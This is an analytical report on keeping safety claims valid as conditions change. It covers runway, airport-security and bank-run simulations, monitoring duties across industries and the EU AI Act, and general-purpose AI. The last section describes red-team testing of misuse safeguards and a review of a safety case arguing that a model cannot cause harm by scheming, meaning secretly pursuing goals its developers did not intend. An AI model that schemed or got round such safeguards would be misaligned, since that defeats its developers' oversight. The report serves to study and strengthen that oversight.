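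These methods take less work than simulation and are easier for outsiders to check. They work well when safeguards fail independently and exact timing doesn't matter, as in the earlier example of a plant with four safeguards. They work less well when how much one safeguard helps depends on what the others are doing. An event tree that used one fixed number for tower alerts would be wrong either in good visibility or in fog. An analyst could draw a separate tree for each, but would first need to know that visibility mattered and by how much.

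The runway study found a dependence of this kind between three safeguards. Red lights across the taxiway signal the waiting crew to stop, and they switch off automatically once the radar shows that the landing aircraft has passed. If the radar shows this while the aircraft is still approaching, the lights go off too early. The alert system gives no warning because it uses the same radar data, and the display in the taxiing aircraft shows the landing aircraft in the wrong place. This error accounts for about 99% of the simulated risk. When all the technical systems work, only about one conflict in 300,000 ends in a collision.

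A careful fault tree could include the shared radar data, so this finding did not require a simulation. The simulation adds the timing, including how long the error lasts and whether a crew happens to look up in time.

*Contrasting safety assessments of a runway incursion scenario* (Stroeve, Blom and Bakker, 2013) compared an event tree with an agent-based model of the same mistake. The two differed considerably on how much each person and machine contributed to the risk. According to Stroeve, the event tree also gave a considerably lower estimate of the risk, because it took too little account of how the pilots, the controller and the alert system depend on one another. This explanation is plausible, but people who develop agent-based models made the comparison, and a disagreement between two models does not show which is closer to the real accident rate.

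Simulation is also useful when it matters where people are at a particular moment. Janssen, Sharpanskykh and Curran (2019), in *AbSRiM*, apply it to security at a regional airport. They first model normal operations, with passengers, check-in staff and security officers. They then add an attacker who looks for the most crowded public area, and staff who try to spot and stop the attacker. They run the simulation repeatedly to estimate the harm an attempted attack would cause. Experts still have to judge how likely an attempt is, because the model contains no information about that.

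If airlines moved several departures to the same hour, the queues would grow and an attack could hurt more people, even with the same building and guards. Janssen and colleagues argue that most existing methods are bad at handling such changes over time and space. They present their simulated airport as an illustration. It shows that the approach is feasible, but not that it predicts attacks better than experts do. They also list agent-based studies of other risks, including floods and the vulnerability of financial institutions.

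People's responses to a change can alter the environment again, which is hard to represent with averages. *Situating Agent-Based Modelling in Population Health Research* (Silverman, Gostoli and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a new road through a neighbourhood. Traffic brings noise and air pollution, and residents who can afford to leave do so. House prices fall, poorer people move in, and the people now exposed to the pollution may be in worse health than those who left. A calculation that applied the new pollution to the original residents would miss this change in the population.

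Such outcomes can sometimes be worked out without simulating them step by step, although Silverman and colleagues say they cannot. Granovetter's basic model has the same kind of sudden jump and needs only one equation. An assessor should try the equation first, and turn to simulation if people differ in whom they respond to or if the order of events matters.

### Different rules can fit the same past

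A model may reproduce the present perfectly and still be wrong about the future. Suppose about 4% of a bank's depositors withdraw their money in an ordinary year. The threshold model gives this result if the average threshold is 25% and the spread is 12 points. The result is the same in a model where 4% of people need their money and nobody pays attention to anyone else. We therefore can't tell from the bank's yearly totals which model is right.

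Suppose a large local employer closes, and 1% of depositors, chosen at random, have to withdraw regardless of what the others do. Withdrawals rise to about 5% in the rival model, but in the threshold model the extra 1% sets off a complete run.

*From Agent Simulation to Social Simulator* (Xue, Zhou et al., 2026), a review of the field, acknowledges that agent-based models often lack convincing evidence that their mechanisms match the real ones. It recommends computational experiments, in which researchers change the inputs systematically and compare the resulting "parallel worlds". This is the right way to learn what causes what inside a model. But both bank models would produce clear, repeatable results in such an experiment, and one would still predict that the bank survives while the other predicts that it fails.

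Running both models is more informative than improving either one, because the differences between their predictions show what to measure. If depositors react to each other, withdrawals should come in bursts and increase after a queue forms outside a branch. The bank could check its daily records for that pattern before any employer closes.

People may also change their rules when conditions change. In the runway model, the landing crew always aborts the landing if it is aware of an alert. That may be a reasonable assumption when false alerts are rare. But crews who fly through GPS spoofing have learned to distrust their terrain warnings, and the same could happen with runway alerts if false ones became common. The simulated benefit of the alerts would then be too high. A modeller can test this by making some crews ignore an alert, but has to think of the possibility first.

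### Who chooses the scenarios

A simulation can explore only the changes people put into it. For the new runway procedure, the researchers collected 153 hazards from databases and from brainstorming sessions with pilots and controllers. They grouped these into eight scenarios and simulated one of the riskier ones. In *Studying Aviation Incidents by Agent-based Simulation and Analysis*, Bosse and Mogles start from a real runway incident and then use the model to look for possible future accidents. This keeps the scenario realistic but limits the search to events close to one that has already happened.

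A more systematic approach is to build a list of scenarios and check how many real events it covers. NLR's *Strengthening air traffic safety management by moving from outcome-based towards risk-based evaluation* (2016), written with the US Federal Aviation Administration, did this for runway incursions, in which an aircraft, vehicle or person is on a runway without permission. The researchers combined 13 features, such as what each aircraft was doing, into 169 main scenarios. The scenarios covered almost 99% of a set of more than 200 real incursions.

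This is good evidence that the list has few gaps for the kinds of incursion that already happen. It is much weaker evidence about a new kind of aircraft or a new way of using runways, because past records contain no examples of either. An incident that does not fit the list may be a sign that the environment has changed, and somebody should add a scenario for it.

The list also helps assessors to learn from minor incidents. US authorities recorded about 1,000 runway incursions a year between 2008 and 2013, and put about 1.2% of them in the two most serious categories. The category depends largely on how close the aircraft came to each other, which is partly luck. A crew who enter a runway by mistake have made the same error whether the next aircraft is 100 metres away or still at its gate. NLR proposes rating each incident by the simulated chance that an incident that began the same way would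 end in a collision. An assessor would then have evidence of where the danger is growing from about 1,000 incidents a year, instead of about a dozen serious ones.

### A better guide to weak points than to probabilities

Modellers can test how much a result depends on inputs they are unsure of. The runway model has 168 such inputs. The researchers judged that 118 had a negligible effect on the uncertainty in the estimated risk, and studied the other 50 using more simulations, published data, and interviews with two pilots and three current or former controllers. They concluded that the true risk could plausibly be 79 times higher or lower than their estimate. Four inputs caused most of this uncertainty: how often the radar error occurs, how long it lasts, how often the taxiing crew look around, and how close the taxiing aircraft must be to the runway before the landing crew react.

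That range is too wide to show whether the procedure is safe enough. The target for this scenario was 0.11 collisions per 100 million flights. The best estimate is about 15 times the target, but the range runs from a fifth of the target to more than 1,200 times it. Even this range is too narrow, because it includes uncertainty about the numbers in the model but not about its structure. For example, the model has no runway controller who might notice the danger and warn the crews, although the researchers expected that a controller would make little difference.

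The weak point found with the model depends much less on the uncertain numbers. The researchers had no radar records to estimate how often the false position occurs. A controller told them that false positions were common but knew of no case of this kind. The table shows what happens if the error is rarer than they assumed.

| Frequency of the radar error | Collisions per 100 million flights | Share caused by the error |
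|---|---|---|
| As assumed | 1.71 | 99% |
| 10 times rarer | 0.19 | 91% |
| 100 times rarer | 0.03 | 51% |

In the last row, the procedure meets its target, but the radar error still causes about half of the risk. In every row, the airport has a good reason to fix that error.

The researchers used the results to list ten possible improvements with pilots, controllers and other experts. One was to control the red lights and the alerts with different data, so that a single error could not make both fail. Another was to have the departing crew do their checklist after lining up, so that they could keep watching for other aircraft. Researchers can add each improvement to the model to check whether it creates a new problem.

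### Checking a simulation against later events

The most convincing test of a model is to record its predictions and compare them with what happens. For rare accidents this takes too long. If a model gives a certain type of runway incursion a 1 in 5,000 chance of ending in a collision, and there are 100 such incursions a year, the average wait for a collision is 50 years. A prediction of 1 in 200 is easier to test, because six years without a collision would cast doubt on it.

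The runway study relied on expert opinion and sensitivity tests, and did not compare its collision estimate with later accidents. Researchers could test a runway model sooner by using its predictions about more common events, such as how close aircraft come to each other, how often crews abort a landing, and how soon crews notice each other. They could record these predictions in advance and compare them with the next year's incidents. A model that passed could still be wrong about collisions, but the comparison would show within a year if its simulated pilots noticed danger much sooner than real ones.

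Testing a model just after a real change in conditions is especially useful. If an airport introduces cockpit alerts or has an unusually foggy winter, the modellers can check whether behaviour changed as much as the simulation predicted. Matching an ordinary year is a weaker test, as the two bank models showed, because a model can do so for the wrong reasons.

### Simulated people driven by language models

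A modeller can also use a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to generate the agents' decisions. Each simulated depositor gets a description, such as "a retired teacher who keeps all her savings in one bank", instead of a threshold. The language model generates that depositor's response to a news story about the bank. This could help simulate unprecedented changes, because the modeller does not have to write a rule for every situation.

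The bank example shows how such agents could be misleading even if their average answers matched those of real people. Suppose real depositors have an average threshold of 25% and a spread of 13 points, so nearly all of them withdraw. If the simulated depositors have the same average but a spread of 11 points, only 2% withdraw. Besides comparing average answers, researchers therefore need to check whether the agents vary as much as real people do and respond to one another in the same way.

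Famous past events make poor tests for these agents. A language model may have learned from news reports and histories how a particular bank run ended, and could reproduce the ending without representing depositors' decisions correctly. An event that took place after the model's training is a fairer test, if the researchers recorded their prediction before it happened. They also have to use the same version of the model throughout an experiment. If the supplier updates it between the runs with and without the outside change, every simulated person may behave differently, and the researchers cannot tell whether the update or the outside change caused the result.

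Modellers can still use agents that have not passed such tests to find scenarios. If the simulation produces a reason for depositors to withdraw that the modellers had not thought of, they can ask real customers about it and then add it to a model whose rules people can inspect.

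## Who has to monitor the environment, and what must they do about a warning?

Somebody has to watch the real environment and act when it changes, even if an assessor has recorded the assumptions behind a safety claim and simulated the changes that might break them. In some industries, the law makes a particular company responsible for this monitoring and response. The rules differ most in when the company must reassess the system's safety.

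### Rules in five sectors

ICAO's Annex 19, the international standard for safety management, requires airlines, airports and air traffic services to practise management of change, a standing process for identifying changes that could affect safety and controlling the risks they bring. A 2014 EU directive requires nuclear plant operators to reassess their plants' safety regularly. The EU's Seveso III Directive covers sites with large amounts of dangerous substances, and the sites with the most must write a safety report on how they prevent major accidents. The EU's Medical Device Regulation and AI Act both require monitoring after sale. The table gives the medical device rules as the EU adopted them in 2017.

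| Sector | Who acts | What starts a review | Is an outside change enough? | By when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | The airline, airport or air traffic service | Any change that could affect safety | Yes | No general deadline |
| Nuclear plants | The plant's operator | The calendar, or an order from the regulator | Yes, but it may have to wait | At least every 10 years |
| Chemical sites | The site's operator | The calendar, a major accident, a significant change to the site, or new facts | Yes, if it counts as a new fact | At least every 5 years |
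| Medical devices | The manufacturer | Data from use, incidents and the calendar | Usually only once it affects the data | Yearly for higher-risk devices; 15 days to report most serious incidents |
| High-risk AI | The provider, usually the developer | Data from use | Usually only once it affects the data | From December 2027 or August 2028 |

Only the aviation rule is triggered by the change itself. EASA's guidance to airlines covers external changes as well as internal ones, so new GPS jamming along a route is enough to start an assessment before any aircraft gets into trouble, provided the airline notices the jamming.

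If a nuclear plant's environment changes soon after one review, the change may not be reviewed for most of a decade unless the regulator steps in. European regulators stepped in after the Fukushima accident by ordering extra tests of their own plants. At a chemical site, new houses next door could count as a new fact, much like the houses below a dam, but the operator would have to decide that they do. Public planning authorities decide whether anyone may build them.

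The rules are vaguer about what to do after a warning than about when to look for one. The nuclear directive, for example, calls for "timely" improvements where they are reasonably practicable. In 2008, engineers at Tokyo Electric Power, which ran the Fukushima plant, calculated that a tsunami there could reach 15.7 metres, far above the plant's defences. The company asked for further study and had not protected the plant against such a wave when one of roughly that height struck in 2011. A deadline and a named person, as in the illustrative record for closed freeway lanes, would have made it harder to delay.

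### What applies to AI in December 2026

According to the European Commission's *Article 72* page, the provider of a high-risk AI system must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime to check that it still meets the AI Act's requirements. High-risk systems include AI for recruitment and credit decisions, and AI in products such as medical devices.

This duty has not yet taken effect. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for listed sensitive uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The 2028 date covers medical devices, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The reasons given in the regulation are delays in technical standards, delays in setting up national authorities, and a heavier compliance burden than expected.

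Other parts of the Act do apply. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists prohibited practices, transparency, staff training in AI and general-purpose models as areas enforced since August 2026. A ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material followed on 2 December.

The Commission's later dates are the better guide to when Article 72 applies, because a provider can hardly check compliance with requirements that do not apply yet. The amended Act also exempts high-risk systems sold before the requirements start, unless someone later changes their design significantly. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* instead lists Article 72 as applying to AI in certain products since 2 August 2026. This reading has some basis in the text, because the postponement names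 only the part of the Act that contains the requirements, and Article 72 is in another part. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) also notes that the general start date did not move.

That exemption applies even if a system's environment changes. A private hospital could buy a sepsis model in 2027 and use it unchanged for ten years while the hospital's patients and laboratory routines changed. The AI Act's monitoring duty would never apply to that model, although the medical device rules might. Only systems intended for public authorities must comply by a fixed date, 2 August 2030, even if nobody redesigns them.

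Even for newer systems, the Act's strongest trigger is a change inside the system. According to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a substantial modification may require reassessing whether the system conforms to the rules. Providers can choose to do more, and Spain's AI agency recommends monitoring plans that adapt to external as well as internal changes, according to Mondaq's *AESIA's Specialised Technical Guides*. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish its own guidance and a template.

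### The trouble with fixed dates

If a change happens at a random moment, the next review comes on average half a review interval later, which is two and a half years at a chemical site and five years at a nuclear plant. Paltrinieri and Reniers (2017), in *Dynamic risk analysis for Seveso sites*, object that a safety report gives a static picture, drawn mostly when engineers design the site, of a site that keeps changing.

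The best interval depends on how fast conditions change. Suppose that a full review costs C, that harmful changes happen λ times a year, and that each adds D a year to expected losses until a review finds it. With a review every T years, the yearly cost is about

C/T + λDT/2

which is lowest when T = √(2C/(λD)). If a review costs €100,000, a harmful change happens once in 20 years, and an unnoticed one costs €160,000 a year, the best interval is five years. If such changes become four times as frequent, it falls to two and a half. A legal interval can therefore become too long because the environment has started to change faster. The formula also favours cheap checks. A €1,000 check that found the same changes would be worth doing every six months. It assumes that every review finds the problem and that somebody fixes it at once, which is generous.

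A refinery fire at Grangemouth in Scotland in June 2000 shows how much a review can miss. *Learning from creeping changes* (Gyenes, 2020) uses it as an example of creeping change, small changes that people ignore or accept as normal until they add up to a large one. Workers had fitted a pipe connection incorrectly in the 1950s, and insulation hid the mistake. Later modifications left the pipework without enough support. Between 1996 and 1998 the unit ran badly, so staff had to shut it down and restart it more often, which repeatedly stressed the pipes.

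The site's 1997/98 safety report nevertheless concluded that the unit's controls "are adequate to prevent the occurrence of a major accident". Over the next two years, nobody reported or investigated incidents of vibration in a pipe. In the 11 weeks before the fire, staff tried to start the unit 19 times and succeeded seven times. The connection then failed, and the leaking vapour caught fire. Everyone escaped unhurt. On a five-year schedule, the next review would not have been due until 2002 or 2003.

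Most of these changes happened inside the refinery, so they resemble practical drift more than environment drift, but a fixed schedule has the same weakness with both.

### Changes too small to trigger a review

Reviewing safety after every important event avoids the wait, but a gradual change may never produce an important event. Suppose a company reviews any change that raises the risk by more than 10%. Eight successive increases of 9% would almost double the risk without a single review. If the company compared each new state with the original assessment instead of the previous state, the second increase would trigger a review.

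People can also overlook a sudden change because nobody has classified it as a change. On early car ferries, the captain could see from the bridge whether the bow doors were open. Designers later switched to doors the captain could not see, and Gyenes reports that nobody put the new design through a management-of-change process. Ferries sailed with open doors several times, and captains asked for indicator lights, but managers did not provide them. In 1987 the Herald of Free Enterprise, the Zeebrugge ferry in Rasmussen's example, left port with its doors open, and 193 people died.

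Gyenes suggests tracking warning signs such as how often a plant has to use its safety equipment. At Grangemouth, this would have shown the growing number of start-ups. However, it is easier to choose a measure after the fire. The paper also does not test whether plants that track such measures have fewer accidents.

Seveso III was the first version of the directive to mention indicators. Paltrinieri and Reniers found that British authorities required all major-hazard sites to measure their safety performance with indicators, while in France and Norway expert bodies recommended this but the national regulations did not mention it.

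### A job that belongs to nobody

The problem in hospitals is more basic, because often nobody is responsible for monitoring. *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* (Owens, Griffen and Damaraju, 2025) reports interviews with 21 people who work with medical AI, mostly in the United States. Ten were specialists in clinical information systems, three were computer scientists, three were clinicians, and five worked on law or ethics. Nearly all of them knew that models get worse as conditions change, but none described a well-funded, structured programme to deal with it.

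Each group had a reason to think monitoring was someone else's job. A machine-learning researcher did not see it as part of research. Hospital IT departments were too busy keeping old software running. Doctors were supposed to catch a model's mistakes but often lacked the time and the expertise. A legal expert compared relying on doctors in this way to sending every player on a football team off the pitch except the goalkeeper. Junior engineers learned how a model worked and then left for better-paid jobs.

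Problems could therefore last a long time. One computer scientist had worked at an institution where a laboratory system, not described as AI, produced wrong results for six months. The errors were discovered only because a researcher thought the data made no sense. Nurses may also see a model fail for one kind of patient, but if each nurse sees only one case, nobody connects them.

Owens and colleagues suggest that hospitals also benefit from not knowing about a harm, because it is then harder to hold them liable. This interpretation is plausible, but the interviewees talked more directly about the fear of being "left behind" by hospitals that adopt AI faster. The study also cannot show how many hospitals have this problem, because the sample is small and the researchers found participants partly through personal contacts.

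One participant wanted the equivalent of a car's service manual, with a check of the data and the model's performance every three months. Another pointed to US hospital laboratories, each of which must appoint a director who is responsible for the quality of its tests, even those a regulator has already approved. A third proposed a new, well-paid job maintaining models.

The laboratory director is the most useful of these models for environment drift. The EU's AI Act puts the main monitoring duty on the provider, but the hospital is the first to know that it has changed a blood test or opened a new ward. A named person in the hospital could report such changes before the AI system's results got worse. Relying on a service manual alone would have the same weakness as relying on fixed dates.

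### What continuous monitoring costs

In *Continuous assurance for AI-driven clinical decision support systems*, Al-Horani and Tadesse (2026) argue that hospitals should monitor clinical AI continuously, because a single test before use relies on conditions staying the same. They propose a review whenever AUROC falls by more than 5% or the calibration slope deviates by more than 20%.

Kopanitsa's four hospital systems provide a rough test of those two limits. Based on the average for each period, the limits would have flagged none of the systems in the first six months and three of the four later, which is late but much better than no warning.

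Their limits for the population stability index would also cause problems in a small hospital. They recommend investigating when the index exceeds 0.1 and retraining the model when it exceeds 0.2. With ten bands and 50 patients a day, chance alone gives an average daily value of nearly 0.2, so the hospital would have the same false alarms as in Singh's simulation and would retrain far too often. Retraining also has risks, since a model can lose some of what it had learned. Al-Horani and Tadesse do say that each institution should adjust the limits to its own patients.

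False alarms also take up staff time. Suppose a hospital has 40 models, checks five indicators for each of them every week, and gets a false alarm from 1% of the checks. That makes 104 false alarms a year. If each one takes four hours to investigate, they take up about a quarter of a full-time job. If each model has a harmful change once every five years, and the checks catch them all, there are also eight real alarms a year, so staff would find nothing wrong in 104 of 112 investigations, or 13 out of 14.

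A review can be worthwhile even if it changes nothing, as long as it could have led to a change. If a hospital's last 50 reviews all ended with "continue monitoring", its managers should find out whether the limits are too strict or the reviewers have no authority to switch a model off. One way to find out is to feed a known fault into a copy of the system and see whether anyone catches it and what they do next.

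For most organisations, the sensible arrangement is to have software monitor conditions constantly, have people investigate only when a change lasts, and do a full review only on a fixed date or after a major change. This costs much less than having people review the system continuously, and it lets them investigate a lasting change before the next scheduled review.

### Does a duty to monitor prevent harm?

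It is hard to measure how much monitoring improves safety, because prevented accidents leave no record and companies that monitor well may be safer for other reasons. Random selection solves both problems. California's workplace safety regulator chose some firms in dangerous industries at random for inspection. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Inspections reduced the injury rate by 9.4%.

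The study is strong evidence that outside checks can prevent common injuries, but weaker evidence for the duties in the table, because the inspectors came from outside the company and the study did not cover rare disasters or changes in the environment.

Monitoring after sale has also revealed a dangerous product. In 2007, Australia's joint replacement registry found that patients with one artificial hip, the DePuy ASR, needed repeat operations unusually often. The manufacturer withdrew it in Australia in 2009 and worldwide in 2010, which must have spared later patients. But the problem was the hip's own design, and patients kept receiving it for two to three years after the warning.

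The AI Act may allow a better test, because from December 2027 providers will have to monitor newly sold high-risk systems but not older ones that stay the same. Researchers could compare how long faults go unnoticed in each group. But the newer systems will differ in other ways too, and someone would have to look for faults in the older ones even though the Act wouldn't require it.

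## How do outside changes affect safety claims about general-purpose AI models?

Most of the monitoring duties described so far apply to systems with a known use, such as predicting sepsis. A general-purpose AI model, such as a large language model, has no single use. Its developer has to decide whether to release it without knowing who will use it, for what, or with which other tools.

*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) contrasts two ways of assessing AI. Traditional safety engineers work "downstream", assessing a system in its context of use, such as a self-driving car on certain roads. People who assess the most advanced AI models mostly work "upstream", looking for abilities that matter in many contexts, such as evading human control or explaining how to make a bomb. People disagree about how much an upstream test can establish.

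### Can a model be safe by itself?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI safety is not a model property* (AI Snake Oil, March 2024) that trying to build a model nobody can misuse is like trying to build a computer nobody can use for bad things. A model often has no information about what the user will do with its answer. For example, a request to find the flaws in a program can look the same whether it comes from the program's owner or an attacker. The harm depends on who is asking, what tools they have and how well other people have defended themselves. All of these can change after the test, so a test of the model cannot settle whether it is safe.

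Kroll and colleagues describe a precedent in aviation. Boeing argued to regulators that a new subsystem in its 737 MAX 8 was acceptable because it had worked well in a military tanker. That record was evidence only about the tanker's version of the subsystem. The airliner's version had important differences that Boeing did not tell pilots about, and fatal accidents followed.

Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some safety measures belong in the model, while others belong in the system around it or in the place where people use it. This is right, and there is a further reason to test models. Some abilities, such as helping a novice make a weapon that could kill thousands of people, are dangerous in almost any society today, so a developer can test for them before release without predicting every use.

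Such a test measures something close to q in the formula for expected harm. Here, q is the chance that the model gives dangerous help when asked. If q is zero for some kind of harm, the model adds nothing to that harm, however many people ask. Otherwise, the risk also depends on the outside world.

A model that scores zero on a task today may succeed next year, without any change to the model, because someone has written better software for it to use. A claim that a model lacks an ability should therefore state which tools the model had in the test.

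### A safety case against misuse

When a model does have a dangerous ability, its developer may argue that safeguards keep the risk low. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through such an argument for an imaginary AI assistant. The safeguards include training the assistant to refuse harmful requests, using software to block dangerous answers, and banning suspicious users. The developer pays a team of testers to try to get past these safeguards and measures how long it takes.

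The developer then has to work out whether that delay is enough to deter people who want to cause harm. The paper estimates the yearly harm as

harm = a × D × average chance of success

Here a is the number of serious attempts a year, and D is the average damage from a successful one. The chance of success depends on how much time each attacker is willing to spend. The developer calculates the harm with the assistant available, subtracts the harm without it, and claims in the safety case that the difference stays below a set limit.

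Tests of the assistant and its safeguards provide only some of the inputs to this calculation. Experts have to estimate how many people will try, how long they will persist, how often they would succeed without the assistant, and how much damage they would do.

As an invented example, suppose novices make 10 attempts a year, each success does $200 million of damage, and the limit on added harm is $15 million a year.

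| Situation | Chance of success without the assistant | Chance of success with it | Yearly harm with it | Harm it adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At release | 1.0% | 1.5% | $30 million | $10 million |
| Twice as many attempts | 1.0% | 1.5% | $60 million | $20 million |
| Better defences halve the damage | 1.0% | 1.5% | $15 million | $5 million |
| Other tools improve | 1.8% | 2.0% | $40 million | $4 million |

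The assistant and its safeguards are the same in every row. In the second row, the assistant exceeds the limit because more people want to cause harm. In the last row, yearly harm has risen by a third, but the assistant passes by a wider margin than at release because attackers could now do most of that damage without it.

Clymer and colleagues expect such changes, so they want the developer to keep testing the safeguards after release. Once the developer sees the risk approach the limit, they want it to restore the risk to an acceptable level within a month, by restricting access if necessary. To check whether a month is fast enough, they simulate a sudden and complete failure of the safeguards. With their example numbers, the risk takes three months to cross the limit, because attackers need time to use the model's help.

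This result assumes that the failure does not prompt more people to try. That is doubtful, since news of the failure could attract them, which would shorten the three months. Clymer and colleagues also acknowledge that the method does not suit harms that an attacker could cause within days. They call their calculation a toy model with very uncertain inputs. It may be most useful for showing which facts about the world a developer needs to watch.

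### Finding software flaws faster than people can fix them

Software security shows these effects well because researchers publish counts of flaws, repairs and attacks. In April 2026, Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find unknown flaws in software and write programs that exploit them. Anthropic first gave it to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing, so they could repair important software before attackers had similar tools. In May, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026), the company said no developer yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such models.

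A flaw may be in software for years before anyone finds it, and the effect of its discovery on safety depends on who learns of it first. Users become safer if the software's maintainers learn of it first and fix it. If attackers do, the program becomes more dangerous even though nobody has altered it, much as a device does when its cryptographic key ages.

The number of known flaws has grown quickly. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the tracking site CVE.ICU had counted 97,664 flaws published in 2026 by 14 November, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. The security company VulnCheck had counted 100,000 a day earlier, and one of its managers attributes most of the surge to people searching for flaws with AI. Some of the rise comes from changes in record-keeping. Two large contributors had expanded their cataloguing and added old flaws to the records, according to Help Net Security's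 *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026).

Repairs have been slower. Anthropic (2026) publishes a list of the flaws its models find in open-source software. VulnCheck reviewed the list in November and counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). By that count, maintainers had fixed about 4% of these flaws.

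Anthropic counts 629 fixed flaws out of 5,087 reported, or 12%. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared this count with VulnCheck's and found that Anthropic includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, while VulnCheck included only those marked "fixed" in the ledger. Anthropic's figure is the better measure of repairs, but a released fix protects only the people who install it.

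Some of the backlog also consists of false alarms. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its reports without an independent check, in some cases because maintainers had asked for every report. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, assessed 34 of Anthropic's reports. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) says that 19 were not security flaws, six were minor and nine were still undecided. VulnCheck sells data about flaws, which may explain its harsh tone, but maintainers still have to spend time on false reports.

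### The same model, with fast and slow repairs

A simple race shows why the speed of repair matters. Suppose a flaw takes R days on average to repair, including the time until users install the fix, and an attacker who is looking for it takes A days on average to find and exploit it. If each is equally likely to happen on any day, the chance that the attacker wins is

R / (R + A)

| Average time to repair (R) | Attacker takes 90 days (A) | Attacker takes 45 days (A) |
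|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 13% | 24% |
| 90 days | 50% | 67% |
| 180 days | 67% | 80% |

A project that repairs flaws in two weeks is safer than one that takes three months, even if only the faster project faces attackers with a new model that halves the time they need. A test of the model would give the same result for both projects.

In May, serious flaws that Mythos had found took about two weeks to fix on average, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude Mythos found over 10,000 major software vulnerabilities*. That average probably understates the delay, because it can include only the flaws already fixed, which were 75 of the 530 serious ones reported by then. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down, with good reason. If a project can fix 10 flaws a month but receives 15, it will have 60 waiting after a year, and a new report will wait six months for its turn.

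Large companies can do much better. Business Standard's *AI tools uncover record software flaws in tech sector, shows database* (2026) reports that Google fixed 433 flaws in a July update to its Chrome browser, compared with 11 in the equivalent update a year earlier, and that Google had found 401 of the 433 itself. AI that finds flaws has probably improved security for Chrome's users.

Some equipment has flaws that will never be fixed. Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025* (2026) describes a supermarket refrigeration controller whose maker stopped issuing fixes in March. When VulnCheck published 14 flaws in it, the first attempt to exploit one came 1 hour and 40 minutes after they appeared in the US government's database. Publication helps owners who hear about it, though all they can do is disconnect the controller from the internet or replace it,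 and it puts other owners at greater risk.

### A steady share of a growing total

VulnCheck finds that attackers exploit about 1.4% of recorded flaws, and that this share has stayed steady. The danger can still grow, because if the number of recorded flaws doubles while the share stays constant, the number of exploited flaws also doubles.

The evidence on the number of exploited flaws is mixed. In July, the US government's list of exploited flaws had shown no rise. But by mid-November, VulnCheck had added 1,363 flaws to its own list. This was 54% more than the 884 newly exploited flaws it identified in all of 2025, a figure reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* (2026). Better detection may account for some of the increase. Zero Day Clock, a site that tracks attacks, does not divide exploited flaws by recorded ones, because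 more organisations can now register flaws, which increases the recorded total without affecting how many flaws attackers use.

Flaws found with AI do not seem unusually attractive to attackers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* (2026) reports that attackers exploited 14 of 1,061 such flaws, or 1.3%, in the first half of 2026. This is encouraging for flaws that researchers find and report, but it is weak evidence about what attackers would do with the same models, because an attacker who finds a flaw with AI does not register it and credit the tool.

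A developer whose safety case relies on quick repairs could track the share of reported flaws that maintainers fix within 90 days, because researchers usually keep a flaw secret for 90 days or until there is a fix. If that share falls below a level chosen in advance, the developer could review who has access to the model.

### When should a developer reassess a model?

In a published safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind argues that the model could not cause severe harm inside the company by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The company reasons that a scheming model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled person and an awareness of its own situation, and tests suggest that Gemini 2.5 Pro does not have enough of either.

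In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett and colleagues (2026) ask developers to state how long a safety case is valid and what would trigger an earlier reassessment, such as a model update, a jump in the model's abilities or a wider range of uses. They also ask for measurable limits tied to the model version and the setting in which it is used, and for a way to detect when something has undermined the case. Six outside reviewers spent about four person-months reviewing DeepMind's safety case.

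The reviewers had particular trouble identifying the setting. The safety case covers "internal deployment", but this could mean a few research teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Android, Search and Gmail. The reviewers ask for a description of who has access, for which tasks, with what tools and under whose supervision.

The reviewers also looked for cases of severe harm that required no stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012, a faulty program at the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Only the CrowdStrike failure exceeded the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm. Both were accidents, so they do not prove that a scheming model could do the same, but they show that the harm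 a mistake can cause depends on what the software is connected to. If Google connected an unchanged model to a more important system, the old safety case might no longer apply.

Most of the triggers the reviewers name concern the developer's own actions. A developer would also need triggers for changes made by other people, such as a sharp rise in attempted misuse, a new tool that makes the model more capable, or a growing backlog of repairs.

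Existing policies have a similar gap. According to Barrett and colleagues, Google DeepMind tests its models at regular intervals and sets its alert levels low enough that new models should not become dangerous before the next test. This margin allows for improvements in the models, but not for outside changes that make them more dangerous.

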